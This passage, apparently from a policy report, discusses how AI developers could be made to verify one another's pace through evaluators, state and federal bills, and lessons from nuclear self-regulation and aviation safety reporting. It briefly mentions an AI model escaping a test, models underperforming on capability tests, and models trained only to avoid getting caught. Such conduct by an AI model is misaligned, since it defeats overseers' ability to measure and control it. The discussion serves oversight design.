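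| Embedded evaluator | Training plans and internal use of models as they develop | Whatever the company withholds |
| Whistleblower | Almost anything that an employee sees | Anything that employees don't recognise as a violation or are afraid to report |

A regulator learns more from incident reports than a rival developer does. Under SB 53, the state publishes information about incidents only in anonymised and aggregated form. OpenAI might learn that some company's model had escaped from a test, but not which company's. Developers must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but these are confidential, although legislators had originally planned to make such assessments public. Confidentiality protects trade secrets and perhaps encourages honesty, but a developer can't be reassured by a rival's report it never sees, unless it trusts the state to act on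 it.

A company that chooses and pays its own auditor has a reason to look for a lenient one. In June, Anthropic (2026) published a framework for regulation that would require developers to engage external evaluators. The Decoder reports that these evaluators could not have financial ties to the developer, and that the plan included a system for rating and assigning them to prevent "evaluator shopping". If an outside body assigned evaluators to every developer in the same way, OpenAI could trust a clean report on Google as much as one on itself.

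California passed two laws on independent verifiers in 2026. SB 813 deals with organisations that verify the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 deals with AI auditors. Standards for verifiers make a clean report more believable, but they help a developer judge its rivals only if the rivals undergo the checks and somebody publishes the results.

Evaluators embedded in a company can see the most, because they are there while managers are still making decisions. If the company skipped a test in March, an auditor who arrives in June may find out, but an embedded evaluator could have objected before the model went into use.

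According to thezvi, developers have so far given evaluators less than the employee-like access they promised. Anthropic withholds customers' conversations and the model's architecture from METR. The conversations matter little for pacing, since an evaluator doesn't need them to find out when a training run began. The architecture matters more because a better one can make a model more capable with the same computing power, and an evaluator who can't see it may notice the improvement only when testing the model.

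The company's control over publication is a separate problem. An evaluator may know that a developer has broken a commitment, while the developer's rivals see a report with the relevant paragraph redacted. METR's right to dispute redactions publicly reduces this problem. A statute could go further and require evaluators to publish a short standard statement, which the company could not edit, on matters such as whether it kept to its declared training dates.

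### Which limits on pace can be measured

Computing power is the easiest thing to count. Running at an average of 40% of full speed, 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second complete 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. An inspector who knows how many chips a company used, and for how long, can check the total against electricity bills and purchase records. But as training methods improve, developers can train a more capable model with the same number of operations, so a fixed cap becomes less strict, just as a legal threshold becomes outdated.

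To enforce Amodei's proposed waiting period, an evaluator would have to know when a new model finished training and when it first worked on its successor. The first date is fairly easy to establish, but the second requires records of which model did what, because developers already use AI for much of their engineering. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, so an evaluator would have to tell the new Claude's code from its predecessor's.

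Anthropic's 14-day wait also exempts safety work, but a tool for studying a model's behaviour can help make the model more capable as well as safer. The evaluator would therefore need a written definition of safety work, and should probably check a sample of the exempt projects.

Limits on capability are closest to what people worry about but the hardest to measure. A regulator could forbid a company to develop a model further once it scored above some level on a test. The company might then train the model to do badly on that test, or the model might recognise the test and underperform without being trained to. OpenAI's suggested measure, perplexity, which reflects how poorly a model predicts text, would be harder to fake if the regulator chose the text and kept it secret. But models with the same perplexity might differ greatly in abilities such as hacking, depending on how companies trained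 them afterwards.

A workable rule might combine these measures. It could require a developer to declare a large training run in advance, which inspectors can verify by counting chips, and then require capability tests before the developer uses the model to help build another. A developer would have to evade both checks to get ahead unnoticed.

### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

The federal bills that have received the most attention would check developers more closely than the states do. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have frozen state laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). One safety group complained that the draft did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI", according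 to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

The draft decided which developers to cover by their revenue. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and nothing to sell could therefore have trained a frontier model without any duties. Seven weeks later, the sponsors introduced its core as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Baeza Garcia (2026) described in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The new bill closes this gap by covering anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its demands increase with a developer's size:

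- **All frontier developers** would publish reports on their models and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- **Large developers** would also publish a safety framework, register with the government and undergo an independent audit every year.
- **Very large developers**, roughly five companies, would also have to retain a licensed verification organisation to assess them continuously.

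Developers and private verifiers would therefore do the testing, and the Commerce Department would receive the results. thezvi points out that the major laboratories already test their models before release, so a testing requirement changes little unless failing a test has consequences.

The FRONTIER Act does provide one serious consequence. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding. A developer that violated the order would face fines of up to $10 million a day, and criminal charges if the violation was wilful.

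Over four weeks, those fines would total $280 million for a single continuing violation, less than the $400 million gain in the earlier example. The threat of prison would probably be a stronger deterrent. But this power is only for emergencies. It wouldn't apply to a developer that moved somewhat too fast without creating an imminent danger, so rivals would get little assurance about that developer's ordinary pace.

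The bill as introduced also gives the government weak means of finding out when to use the brake. A verification organisation that discovered an imminent danger would have to tell the government within 72 hours, but only the largest developers would have such an organisation. The government could not issue subpoenas or demand documents, and the new office in charge would start with no money of its own. The FRONTIER Act left out the strong whistleblower protections in the Great American AI Act draft, so an employee could lose their job for reporting a hidden accident to the Commerce Department.

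On the other hand, developers would have to report any loss of control over a model, even if nobody was hurt. That would probably include an escape like the one at OpenAI in July. A company could respond by making models that don't try to escape, or by training them only to avoid getting caught. Either would lead to fewer reports, so the regulator would need evaluators inside the company to tell which the company had done.

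Some critics worry more about the official who can stop a model than about the companies. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, calls the regulator the single point of failure in Amodei's similar plan. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this concern by requiring the government to justify an order at an expedited hearing and lift it once the danger has passed. These protections also matter for coordination, because a developer would have less reason to hold back if it expected officials to suspend its models but spare those of a politically favoured rival.

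Neither proposal has become law. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would let stricter state laws stand, though by the end of the month she had not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast. Her new version would therefore set a national minimum instead of a ceiling. Any bill that does not pass by early January will expire with the current Congress, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

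Lau and colleagues count at least 259 Democrats in the next House and 56 in the Senate. If they all supported a bill, it would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that can end a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the career advice group 80,000 Hours, sees better prospects for narrower measures such as whistleblower protections and mandatory incident reports. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, he warns that winning enough votes to override a veto might require weakening the rules until they were of little use.

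## What nuclear power shows

Companies sometimes accept closer inspection than the law requires. American nuclear operators did so after the Three Mile Island accident, even though a regulator could already shut them down.

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at a reactor at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the cooling water, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had made the same mistake. That reactor avoided a meltdown because it was running at low power, but the operators in Pennsylvania never learned what had gone wrong there.

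Little radiation escaped, yet the accident hurt the whole industry. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, issued no new operating licences for almost a year. Utilities with good records faced the same frightened public as the plant's owner. A company could run its own reactor perfectly and still lose it because of a mistake in another state. Joseph Rees's study of the industry, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from this predicament.

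However, companies that depend on one another's reputations have a reason to keep problems quiet as well as to fix them. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging evidence about both companies began to emerge. Other plant owners then pressed the two sides to settle, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025).

### How operators inspect one another

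In December 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they pay for themselves. Their own chief executives fill most of its board. Its main tool is the plant evaluation:

1. **Inspection:** INPO staff, joined by experienced employees of other utilities, visit each plant, normally about every two years. They watch operators and maintenance crews at work as well as reading the records.
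2. **Exit meeting:** The team presents its findings to the utility's chief executive in person.
3. **Rating:** INPO gives the plant an overall grade from 1, the best, to 5.
4. **Comparison:** At an annual meeting, INPO shows the assembled chief executives how every plant scored, by name.
5. **Follow-up:** A plant with a poor grade gets extra visits, and INPO brings its next evaluation forward.
6. **Insurance:** The report also goes to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a company that the utilities own together and that insures their plants against damage and long shutdowns.

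NEIL sells insurance only to INPO members. Trout reports that NEIL also uses INPO's inspections to decide whom to cover and what to charge. A utility could in theory leave INPO, but it would then have to find another insurer for a plant worth billions of dollars.

INPO keeps the grades from the public, arguing that people speak more freely to an inspector who won't publish what they say. In 1992, a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold INPO reports on plant incidents from an advocacy group that had requested them. For coordination, INPO's confidential grades have an advantage over the anonymised incident summaries under California's SB 53, because a utility's chief executive learns which other utilities are failing and can do something about it.

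### Paying for another operator's accident

Operators also have a financial interest in each other's safety. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited what a plant's owner could owe the public after an accident, which helped attract private investors. In 1975, Congress amended the act to make operators help pay for one another's accidents.

The operator of each site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident does more damage than that, operators across the country owe an equal share of the rest for each large reactor they run, up to about $158 million per reactor, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). NRC's *Nuclear Insurance* counts 95 reactors in the pool, so it could provide about $15 billion. A court can add up to 5% to each share. If the damage exceeds that too, Congress has to decide what to do.

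Suppose an accident causes $8 billion of damage. The site's insurance covers $500 million, which leaves $7.5 billion, or about $79 million for each reactor. A company with ten reactors in other states would pay $790 million for an accident it had nothing to do with.

This gives every operator a reason to want the others inspected, but not to pay for all the inspections itself. Suppose inspections costing $10 million a year would reduce the expected damage by $95 million a year. The owner of a single reactor would save only $1 million, so it would not spend $10 million to have every reactor inspected. If the owners of all 95 reactors split the cost of an institute to do the inspections, they would each pay about $105,000 and save $1 million per reactor.

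Trout points out that nuclear operators had been liable for each other's accidents since 1975 but set up no effective system of self-regulation until after Three Mile Island. He thinks one reason is that they paid nothing in advance. A possible bill for somebody else's accident probably seemed remote until an accident happened.

### Asleep at Peach Bottom

The Philadelphia Electric Company's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows what peer pressure could and could not do. Its history is known in unusual detail because the company's president, Austin, forwarded INPO's confidential account of it to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

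In December 1984, INPO found clear signs of decline at Peach Bottom and told the company's two top executives. A year later it gave the plant a grade of 5. INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the chief executive, met him privately and wrote again. Managers reacted defensively. INPO again evaluated the plant ahead of schedule in late 1986 and raised the grade to 4.

The NRC had no more success with warnings. In June 1986 it fined the company $200,000 for operators' errors, and in November the NRC's chairman met the company's chief executive to express concern. The reactors kept running, even though NEIL had been entitled to INPO's evaluation reports on the company's plants since 1984.

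Late in 1986, the company hired six engineers from General Electric and placed them on the operating shifts to make the crews more professional. The engineers saw operators asleep in the control room and complained to the company's managers. When that achieved nothing, they went to the NRC. The agency received the information on 24 March 1987 and ordered the plant to shut down on 31 March, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987).

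The company's later interviews produced allegations that almost every control room operator had slept or been inattentive at some time. Some had played video games or held rubber-band fights. INPO had known for years that discipline was poor, but not that it was this bad. INPO asked to see the interviews in December 1987, and the company first refused. As a private institute, INPO had no power to demand documents, so Pate had to argue at length with the chief operating officer before INPO could read them.

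By then Peach Bottom had received another 5, six months after the shutdown. On 11 January 1988, Pate sent the company's board a twelve-page letter in which he called the situation "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He blamed senior management and complained that only people at the plant had lost their jobs. He asked the company to give copies to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the leaders of the NRC.

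Austin sent the letter to the NRC on 29 January and resigned five days later, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2019). The NRC later proposed a record fine of $1.25 million, with smaller fines for 33 individual operators (Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*). The two reactors restarted in May and December 1989, after shutdowns of more than two years (Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*). The lost electricity sales must have cost the company far more than the fines.

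Rees argues that peer pressure worked in this industry because the NRC backed it, and the Peach Bottom case supports his argument. INPO pressed the executives for more than two years without stopping the danger, and an NRC order stopped it in a week. But the order alone didn't change how the company was run. Months later, its executives were still telling the NRC that the operators were the problem. INPO knew the company well enough to contradict them, and it could increase the pressure on them by taking its view to the regulator and the insurer.

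Trout, citing Rees, says INPO got a utility's top executives removed by leaking information to the NRC. If he means Peach Bottom, "leaking" is the wrong word, because Pate openly asked the company to hand over the letter.

The six engineers resemble the evaluators who now work inside Anthropic. The engineers saw what visiting inspectors had missed, but telling their managers achieved nothing. Their knowledge became useful when they took it to an agency that could close the plant.

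### What improved, and why

American reactors became much more reliable after 1980. The usual measure is the capacity factor, the electricity a reactor generates as a share of what it would generate at full power all year. The figures up to 2000 come from the US Energy Information Administration, and the latest comes from Neill (2026).

| Year | Average capacity factor |
|---|---|
| 1978 | 64.5% |
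| 1980 | 56.3% |
| 1987 | 57.4% |
| 1990 | 66.0% |
| 2000 | 88.1% |
| 2025 | 92.7% |

INPO's admirers often start from 1980, which overstates its effect because the accident had just pulled the average capacity factor down. The timing also weakens their case, since the capacity factor rose by only about 1 point in INPO's first seven years and by more than 30 points in the following thirteen. Part of the reason for the slow start is that reactors stood idle in the early 1980s while their owners made changes that the NRC had ordered after the accident, and new habits also take years to spread.

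Unplanned automatic shutdowns, in which a safety system detects a problem and stops the reactor, fit INPO's story better. A typical reactor had about seven in 1980, perhaps two in 1990 and fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. The NRC also counts "significant events", such as the failure of important safety equipment. These fell from nearly one per reactor per year in the late 1980s to fewer than one per ten reactors by about 2000. No American power reactor has melted down since 1979.

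Nobody can say how much of this INPO achieved. Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it (Society of Environmental Journalists' *A Critical Moment For The Nuclear Safety Policeman*), so researchers can't compare members with non-members, as they did for the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. The NRC also tightened its rules and enforcement in the same years. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017) harshly criticises the agency's own management but credits NRC interventions with restoring good habits at several plants. INPO's Jeff Place says the utilities' own teams deserve "the bulk of the credit" (American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026)).

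Competition helped as well. From the late 1990s, price-regulated utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that competed in wholesale electricity markets. A regulated utility could usually recover its costs from customers even if its reactor ran poorly. The new owners earned nothing from a reactor that wasn't running. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram (2012) found that operating performance rose by about 10%, mainly because the reactors spent less time out of service. In *Unbundling the Atom*, Benson (2019) calls these results dramatic.

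Some policymakers had feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compares changes in measures of safety at reactors that were sold and at reactors that weren't, and finds that safety improved after the sales. Hausman's shorter account, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (2014), concludes more cautiously that safety did not worsen and may have improved. Both groups of reactors belonged to INPO and answered to the NRC, so neither body explains the difference between them. Her explanation is that owners lose money when a safety incident stops their reactors from selling power.

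These measures cover common, mostly minor events, and a plant can do well on them while a more serious problem develops. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, the plant that had nearly provided the warning for Three Mile Island, found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor. Only a thin inner lining still held back the pressure. Two decades of visits by INPO and the NRC had not prevented the damage.

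### The rising price of a reactor

Critics of regulation draw a different lesson from nuclear power. In *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981), Charles Komanoff found that the cost of building American reactors, adjusted for inflation, rose 142% between 1971 and 1978, from $366 to $887 per kilowatt of capacity. The cost of coal plants, which also had to meet stricter environmental rules, rose 68%. Komanoff, a critic of nuclear power, attributed most of the reactors' increase to safety requirements, which regulators tightened as more plants opened.

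After the Three Mile Island accident, utilities had to change the designs of many half-built plants again. Delay is expensive even when no one is working on the site, because interest accumulates. If a utility has borrowed $5 billion at 10% interest and the plant opens five years late, the debt grows to about $8 billion. Utilities cancelled dozens of reactors, and for about three decades after 1978 they ordered no new ones.

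Abandoning the reactors also led to deaths, because much of the electricity came from coal instead. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen (2013), in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power*, estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution worldwide by 2009. If rules that made reactors safer also kept many from opening, they may have caused more deaths than they prevented. Someone who believes advanced AI will cure diseases can make the same objection to limiting the pace of its development.

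Researchers disagree about how much of the cost increase safety regulation caused. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) attributes more than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" costs such as supervising labour, not to the reactor's hardware. Regulation may be behind some of these soft costs too, since a supervisor may be on site because a regulator wants every weld documented. The cost of the containment building, which is there purely for safety, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, but regulation explained only part of that. Workers were also much less productive than the industry had expected.

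*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) reports that costs rose about 23% a year among American reactors begun between 1967 and 1972 and finished before Three Mile Island. In South Korea, where one utility built similar reactors repeatedly, costs fell. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2017) objected that these figures leave out interest and so understate the cost of delays. But the contrast between the two countries suggests that safety rules raise costs most when they keep changing during construction.

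The cost studies also measure what it took to build reactors, whereas INPO inspects how people run them. Orders for new reactors had all but stopped before INPO existed. Still, supporters of an AI counterpart can't cite only the favourable part of this history, because the agency that gave INPO's criticism its force also kept changing its own requirements. *Putting Nuclear Regulatory Costs in Context*, a report critical of the agency from the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, estimates the regulatory burden on an average operating plant at $60 million a year.

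An AI law could avoid some of this by fixing its requirements before a developer begins training. If a regulator added a new test halfway through a training run that had already cost $1 billion, the developer would be in much the same position as a utility with a half-built reactor.

### An INPO for AI

Several people have recently proposed that AI developers copy the nuclear operators. The most direct proposal comes from David Victor, a professor at the University of California, San Diego, who sits on INPO's advisory board. In *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), he distinguishes regulation that helps companies learn about new risks from regulation that restricts and punishes them. INPO helps nuclear operators learn, and he wants the large American AI companies to build a consortium that does the same for them. It could begin with a few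 companies and expand abroad later.

Victor thinks Anthropic's embedded evaluators do something similar but lack the necessary independence. He also doubts that AI companies would lend their best engineers to inspect rivals, as nuclear utilities do, because the companies would fear losing the engineers and trade secrets. He would instead hire full-time reviewers and pay them enough to stay.

Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, would start with insurance. Congress would require the leading developers to insure against catastrophes. The requirement would be designed to encourage them to form a mutual insurer, which they would own together, as the utilities own NEIL. Each developer would then have a financial reason to inspect the others, and one that failed an inspection badly could lose the insurance it legally needed. But Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at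 most about $20 billion, less than 1% of the $3 trillion disaster in the earlier examples, so the inspections would matter more than the payouts.

Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (2026), likewise calls the AI companies hostages of one another and presents the nuclear industry as a blueprint, though he considers government regulation essential. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been working on their own standards body, but they have modeled it on finance (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*).

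AI has one clear advantage over nuclear power in that it has only a handful of frontier developers, whereas INPO had to win over dozens of utilities. In the inspection example, if five developers shared the $95 million of expected damage equally, each would save $19 million, so any one of them would gain even by paying the whole $10 million itself.

An accident at one AI developer could plausibly hurt all the others, but this is less certain than it was in nuclear power. If a model caused a blackout, Congress might restrict every developer, including the careful ones. So far, the break-in at Hugging Face and the incidents that followed have led to no such law, and Victor doubts that any of them was serious enough to produce real self-regulation. Customers can also switch AI companies after an accident, whereas a household in Pennsylvania in 1979 could not choose a different utility, so the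 other utilities had nothing to gain from Three Mile Island.

That lack of competition is the usual reason for doubting that a body like INPO would work in other industries. In *Deep Water* (2011), the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended that oil companies copy INPO, but warned that they compete with one another and guard their technology. The industry set up a Center for Offshore Safety that year inside its lobbying association, although the commission had wanted a body independent of the association.

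Yet INPO survived the arrival of competition in the late 1990s, and safety did not suffer. A more important difference may be what a company gains by being careless. A reactor's owner earns money by keeping it running for decades, and a careless owner risks a shutdown like Peach Bottom's. An AI developer that skips a test, however, may release its model weeks before its rivals. Peer inspection helps companies do what is already profitable in the long run, but nothing in INPO's history shows that it could persuade a company to give up a lead.

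AI also changes faster than nuclear power. American reactors are mostly variations on two designs, and many have run for more than 40 years, so INPO could turn one plant's experience into advice for another. An AI developer may train several generations of models in the two years between INPO's usual visits. An AI institute would therefore need evaluators at the companies all the time, and its advice would go out of date much sooner, although *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes researchers who borrow from nuclear safety rules as quite optimistic about adapting them to AI.

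AI also has no equivalent of the NRC. Victor thinks fear of government intervention drives companies to regulate themselves, and that the government seems to have lost the ability to make a credible threat of intervening in AI. This is a serious problem for his own proposal, because an AI institute that found a developer run as badly as Peach Bottom could show the other chief executives its bad grade but would have no regulator to write to. The FRONTIER Act would create a regulator with the power to suspend a model, but only in an emergency.

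Even INPO can no longer count on everyone joining. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that several start-ups developing new kinds of reactor are reluctant to become members. These start-ups still need the NRC's permission to operate a commercial reactor, but an AI developer that stayed out of a voluntary institute could operate without anyone's permission.

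## What aviation shows

An American airline needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to carry passengers, and the FAA can revoke it. Even so, much of what the agency knows about near-accidents comes from airlines and crews who volunteer the information. To get it, Congress and the FAA had to limit how officials could publish it or use it against the people who supplied it.

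### A warning that stayed at one airline

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early in cloud while approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The approach chart showed the altitude limits poorly, and the crew misunderstood air traffic controllers' terms. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach. They told United's new anonymous reporting programme, and other United pilots and the FAA learned of the danger, according to NASA's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996). But nobody had a reliable way to warn crews at other airlines.

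The FAA announced a national reporting programme in 1975. It quickly recognised that people would not trust a programme run by the agency that enforces the rules, as *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting* explains, so it asked NASA to run it. NASA does aviation research as well as space missions, and it can't punish pilots. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began work in April 1976. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current procedure:

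1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else sends NASA a report of a mistake or hazard.
2. If the report describes a crime or an accident, NASA passes it to the authorities with the names still attached.
3. Otherwise, NASA sends the strip bearing the reporter's name back as a receipt, keeps no copy, and deletes anything that could identify the people involved.
4. NASA alerts the FAA and others to urgent hazards, and publishes regular findings.

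The FAA can't use these reports as evidence in enforcement, but it can still act if it learns of a violation in some other way. Even then, it won't fine the reporter or suspend their licence if they filed the report within 10 days, the violation was inadvertent and their first in five years, and it involved no crime, accident or lack of competence. A pilot who accidentally strays into restricted airspace therefore has a good reason to report it promptly, since a controller may have noticed.

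By 1996, NASA had processed more than 338,000 reports and, by its own account, had never exposed a reporter.

### What an airline risks by sharing

Airlines also collect information themselves. In an Aviation Safety Action Program, employees report problems to a panel that includes representatives of their airline and the FAA. In Flight Operations Quality Assurance, an airline downloads flight-recorder data from ordinary flights and looks for trends, such as crews landing too fast at a particular airport.

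Suppose an airline discovers that 3% of its landings at one airport are too fast. If it gives that figure to the FAA, a newspaper might obtain it under the Freedom of Information Act. Passengers might then switch to a competitor that never checks its landings and may be worse, and a lawyer might use the figure in a lawsuit. Airlines therefore let FAA staff inspect flight data on the airlines' premises but would not let them take it away, according to the FAA's *Protection of Voluntarily Submitted Information* (2001).

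An assurance game shows why confidentiality matters. Suppose two airlines could each save $6 million a year by learning from the other's data, and an airline can see the shared data only if it contributes. If sharing costs each airline $5 million in bad publicity and lawsuits, an airline gains $1 million if both share and loses $5 million if it shares alone. It will share only if it is at least 83% confident that the other will. If a law keeps the data confidential and cuts the cost to $500,000, the airline needs only 8% confidence, so the law would help competitors coordinate without fining anyone.

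Congress passed such a law in 1996, and the FAA put it into effect with a rule in 2001. The FAA must withhold voluntarily supplied safety information if it finds that disclosure would discourage people from supplying it, that the information helps the FAA do its job, and that withholding it is consistent with safety. The FAA normally decides this before a programme starts, so that airlines know what to expect.

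The protection has gaps. A court can order the FAA to hand over the information, and the rule doesn't cover anything that companies have to submit by law. If air traffic control reports the same incident separately, that report isn't protected either. The rule itself also doesn't stop the FAA from punishing an airline for what it reveals. Whether it does depends on each programme's policy.

Some commenters on the draft rule objected that the public needs to see how the government responds to safety problems. Others wanted the FAA to make airlines hand over the data. The FAA replied that companies under a legal duty to report tend to report "exactly what is required and nothing more".

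State AI laws already require developers to report serious incidents, but a protected channel for reporting near misses could still add a great deal. The airlines' version would be difficult to copy. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so rivals might guess which one an anonymous report described. A report on how a model nearly escaped from a test might also reveal what the model can do, whereas an airline reveals few commercial secrets by reporting that a plane landed too fast.

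### The Commercial Aviation Safety Team

In the late 1990s, airlines, manufacturers and unions went beyond sharing information and formed joint groups. The airlines' trade association, Boeing and a pilots' union founded one in January 1997, according to Bozin's *Commercial Aviation Safety Team*. Later that year, the FAA and the industry formed its successor, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST). CAST's members have included airlines, manufacturers, pilots' and controllers' unions, the FAA, NASA and the Defense Department.

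Two national commissions had just called for an 80% cut in the accident rate by 2007. The FAA set a goal of cutting fatal accidents per million flight hours by 80%, according to Congress's auditing arm (GAO, 2000).

To choose its measures, CAST's analysts went through past crashes event by event and listed actions that could have interrupted each sequence. They rated how effective each action would be, how confident they were in that rating, and how often the problem was likely to recur. Another group then considered cost and practicality. For example, a $50 million measure that would prevent half of the accidents behind 20% of the risk removes 10% of the risk. A $45 million measure that would prevent 90% of the accidents behind 5% of the risk removes only 4.5%, so CAST would prefer to start with the $50 million measure.

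Airlines adopt these measures voluntarily. But according to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018), the agency's inspectors check that each airline has considered the risks that CAST identified, and may watch an airline more closely if it hasn't. By 2018, CAST's members had adopted more than 100 measures.

A shared database now gives CAST information about problems that haven't yet caused a crash. In 2018 the database's contributors accounted for 99% of American commercial airline operations. The data showed, for instance, that systems warning pilots of nearby terrain sometimes went off when there was no danger, and that pilots were starting to ignore them. CAST recommended two changes, and reports of false alarms fell.

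Good data helps only if someone acts on it. In January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found that helicopters and airliners had already come close to each other near the airport more than 15,000 times over about three years.

### How much of the 83% was CAST's work

The FAA reports that the risk of dying on a commercial flight in the United States fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. It attributes the drop to CAST's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities", though people often credit CAST alone. The federal road safety agency gives the same figure and qualification (NHTSA, 2016).

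The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. Air Carrier Safety Data* lists 1 death in 1998, 531 in 2001 (the year of the September 11 attacks), and 3 in 2008. The 83% figure must therefore come from an estimate of underlying risk or from averages over several years, not from a simple comparison of deaths in 1998 and 2008. The FAA's account doesn't explain the calculation. The figure also measures the risk of death, whereas the original 80% target was for the rate of fatal accidents, so it doesn't show that the industry met the target.

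Flying became much safer. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that American airlines had 71 fatal accidents from 1983 to 2000 and 23 from 2001 to 2017. But the improvement began long before CAST. According to a study described by Werfelman (2024), the risk of dying on a scheduled flight has roughly halved every decade for fifty years. The Flight Safety Foundation puts the worldwide risk at 1 in 750,000 in 1978–1987, 1 in 1.3 million in the next decade and 1 in 2.7 million in the decade after that.

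If the American risk had halved anyway, it would have fallen from 100 to 50, but it actually fell to 17. The long-term trend would then explain 50 of the 83 percentage points, leaving at most 33 for CAST and everything else that was new. This estimate is rough because the trend is global and may partly result from earlier cooperation such as ASRS.

Technology and law contributed too. By early 2009, no aircraft with a working terrain warning system had ever flown into the ground while under control, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (2009). Engineers invented these systems, CAST promoted them, and the FAA required them on American airliners by 2005. It is hard to divide the credit among them.

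### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation also offers a clear example of competition undermining safety. In December 2010, Airbus launched the A320neo, a new version of its A320 that burned about 15% less fuel. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft. In 2011, with American Airlines about to order hundreds of Airbuses, it decided to put new engines on its 737 instead.

The bigger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. It relied on a single sensor at a time, and Boeing left it out of the pilots' manual. Airlines wanted an aircraft that their existing 737 pilots could fly without expensive simulator sessions. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the MAX required simulator sessions.

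In October 2018, a Lion Air MAX crashed shortly after take-off in Indonesia, killing 189 people. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157 (JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020)). The two crashes killed 346 people in total (Levin's *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says* (2020)). Both times, a false sensor reading had set off MCAS. Between the crashes, an FAA analysis estimated that the MAX might have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing didn't fix it, but the agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

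The FAA had certified the MAX, but Boeing's employees did much of the work. Under delegated certification, the FAA authorises a manufacturer to carry out safety checks that the agency would otherwise do itself (Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*). Almost all aircraft manufacturers do this, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. Delegation saves public money and uses the engineers who know the design best, but Boeing pays those engineers and can promote them.

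Democratic staff of the House transportation committee blamed production pressure, faulty assumptions, concealment, conflicts of interest among the employees who did the FAA's work, and Boeing's influence over the agency. They called the FAA's oversight "grossly insufficient" (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures* reports that managers had put countdown clocks in conference rooms to remind staff of the schedule.

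Republican and nonpartisan investigators reached similar conclusions. Staff for the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests while the agency was deciding whether the MAX could fly again. The DOT Office of Inspector General concluded in *Weaknesses in FAA’s Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* that the employees who did the FAA's work at Boeing were not independent enough. It also found that the FAA hadn't fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

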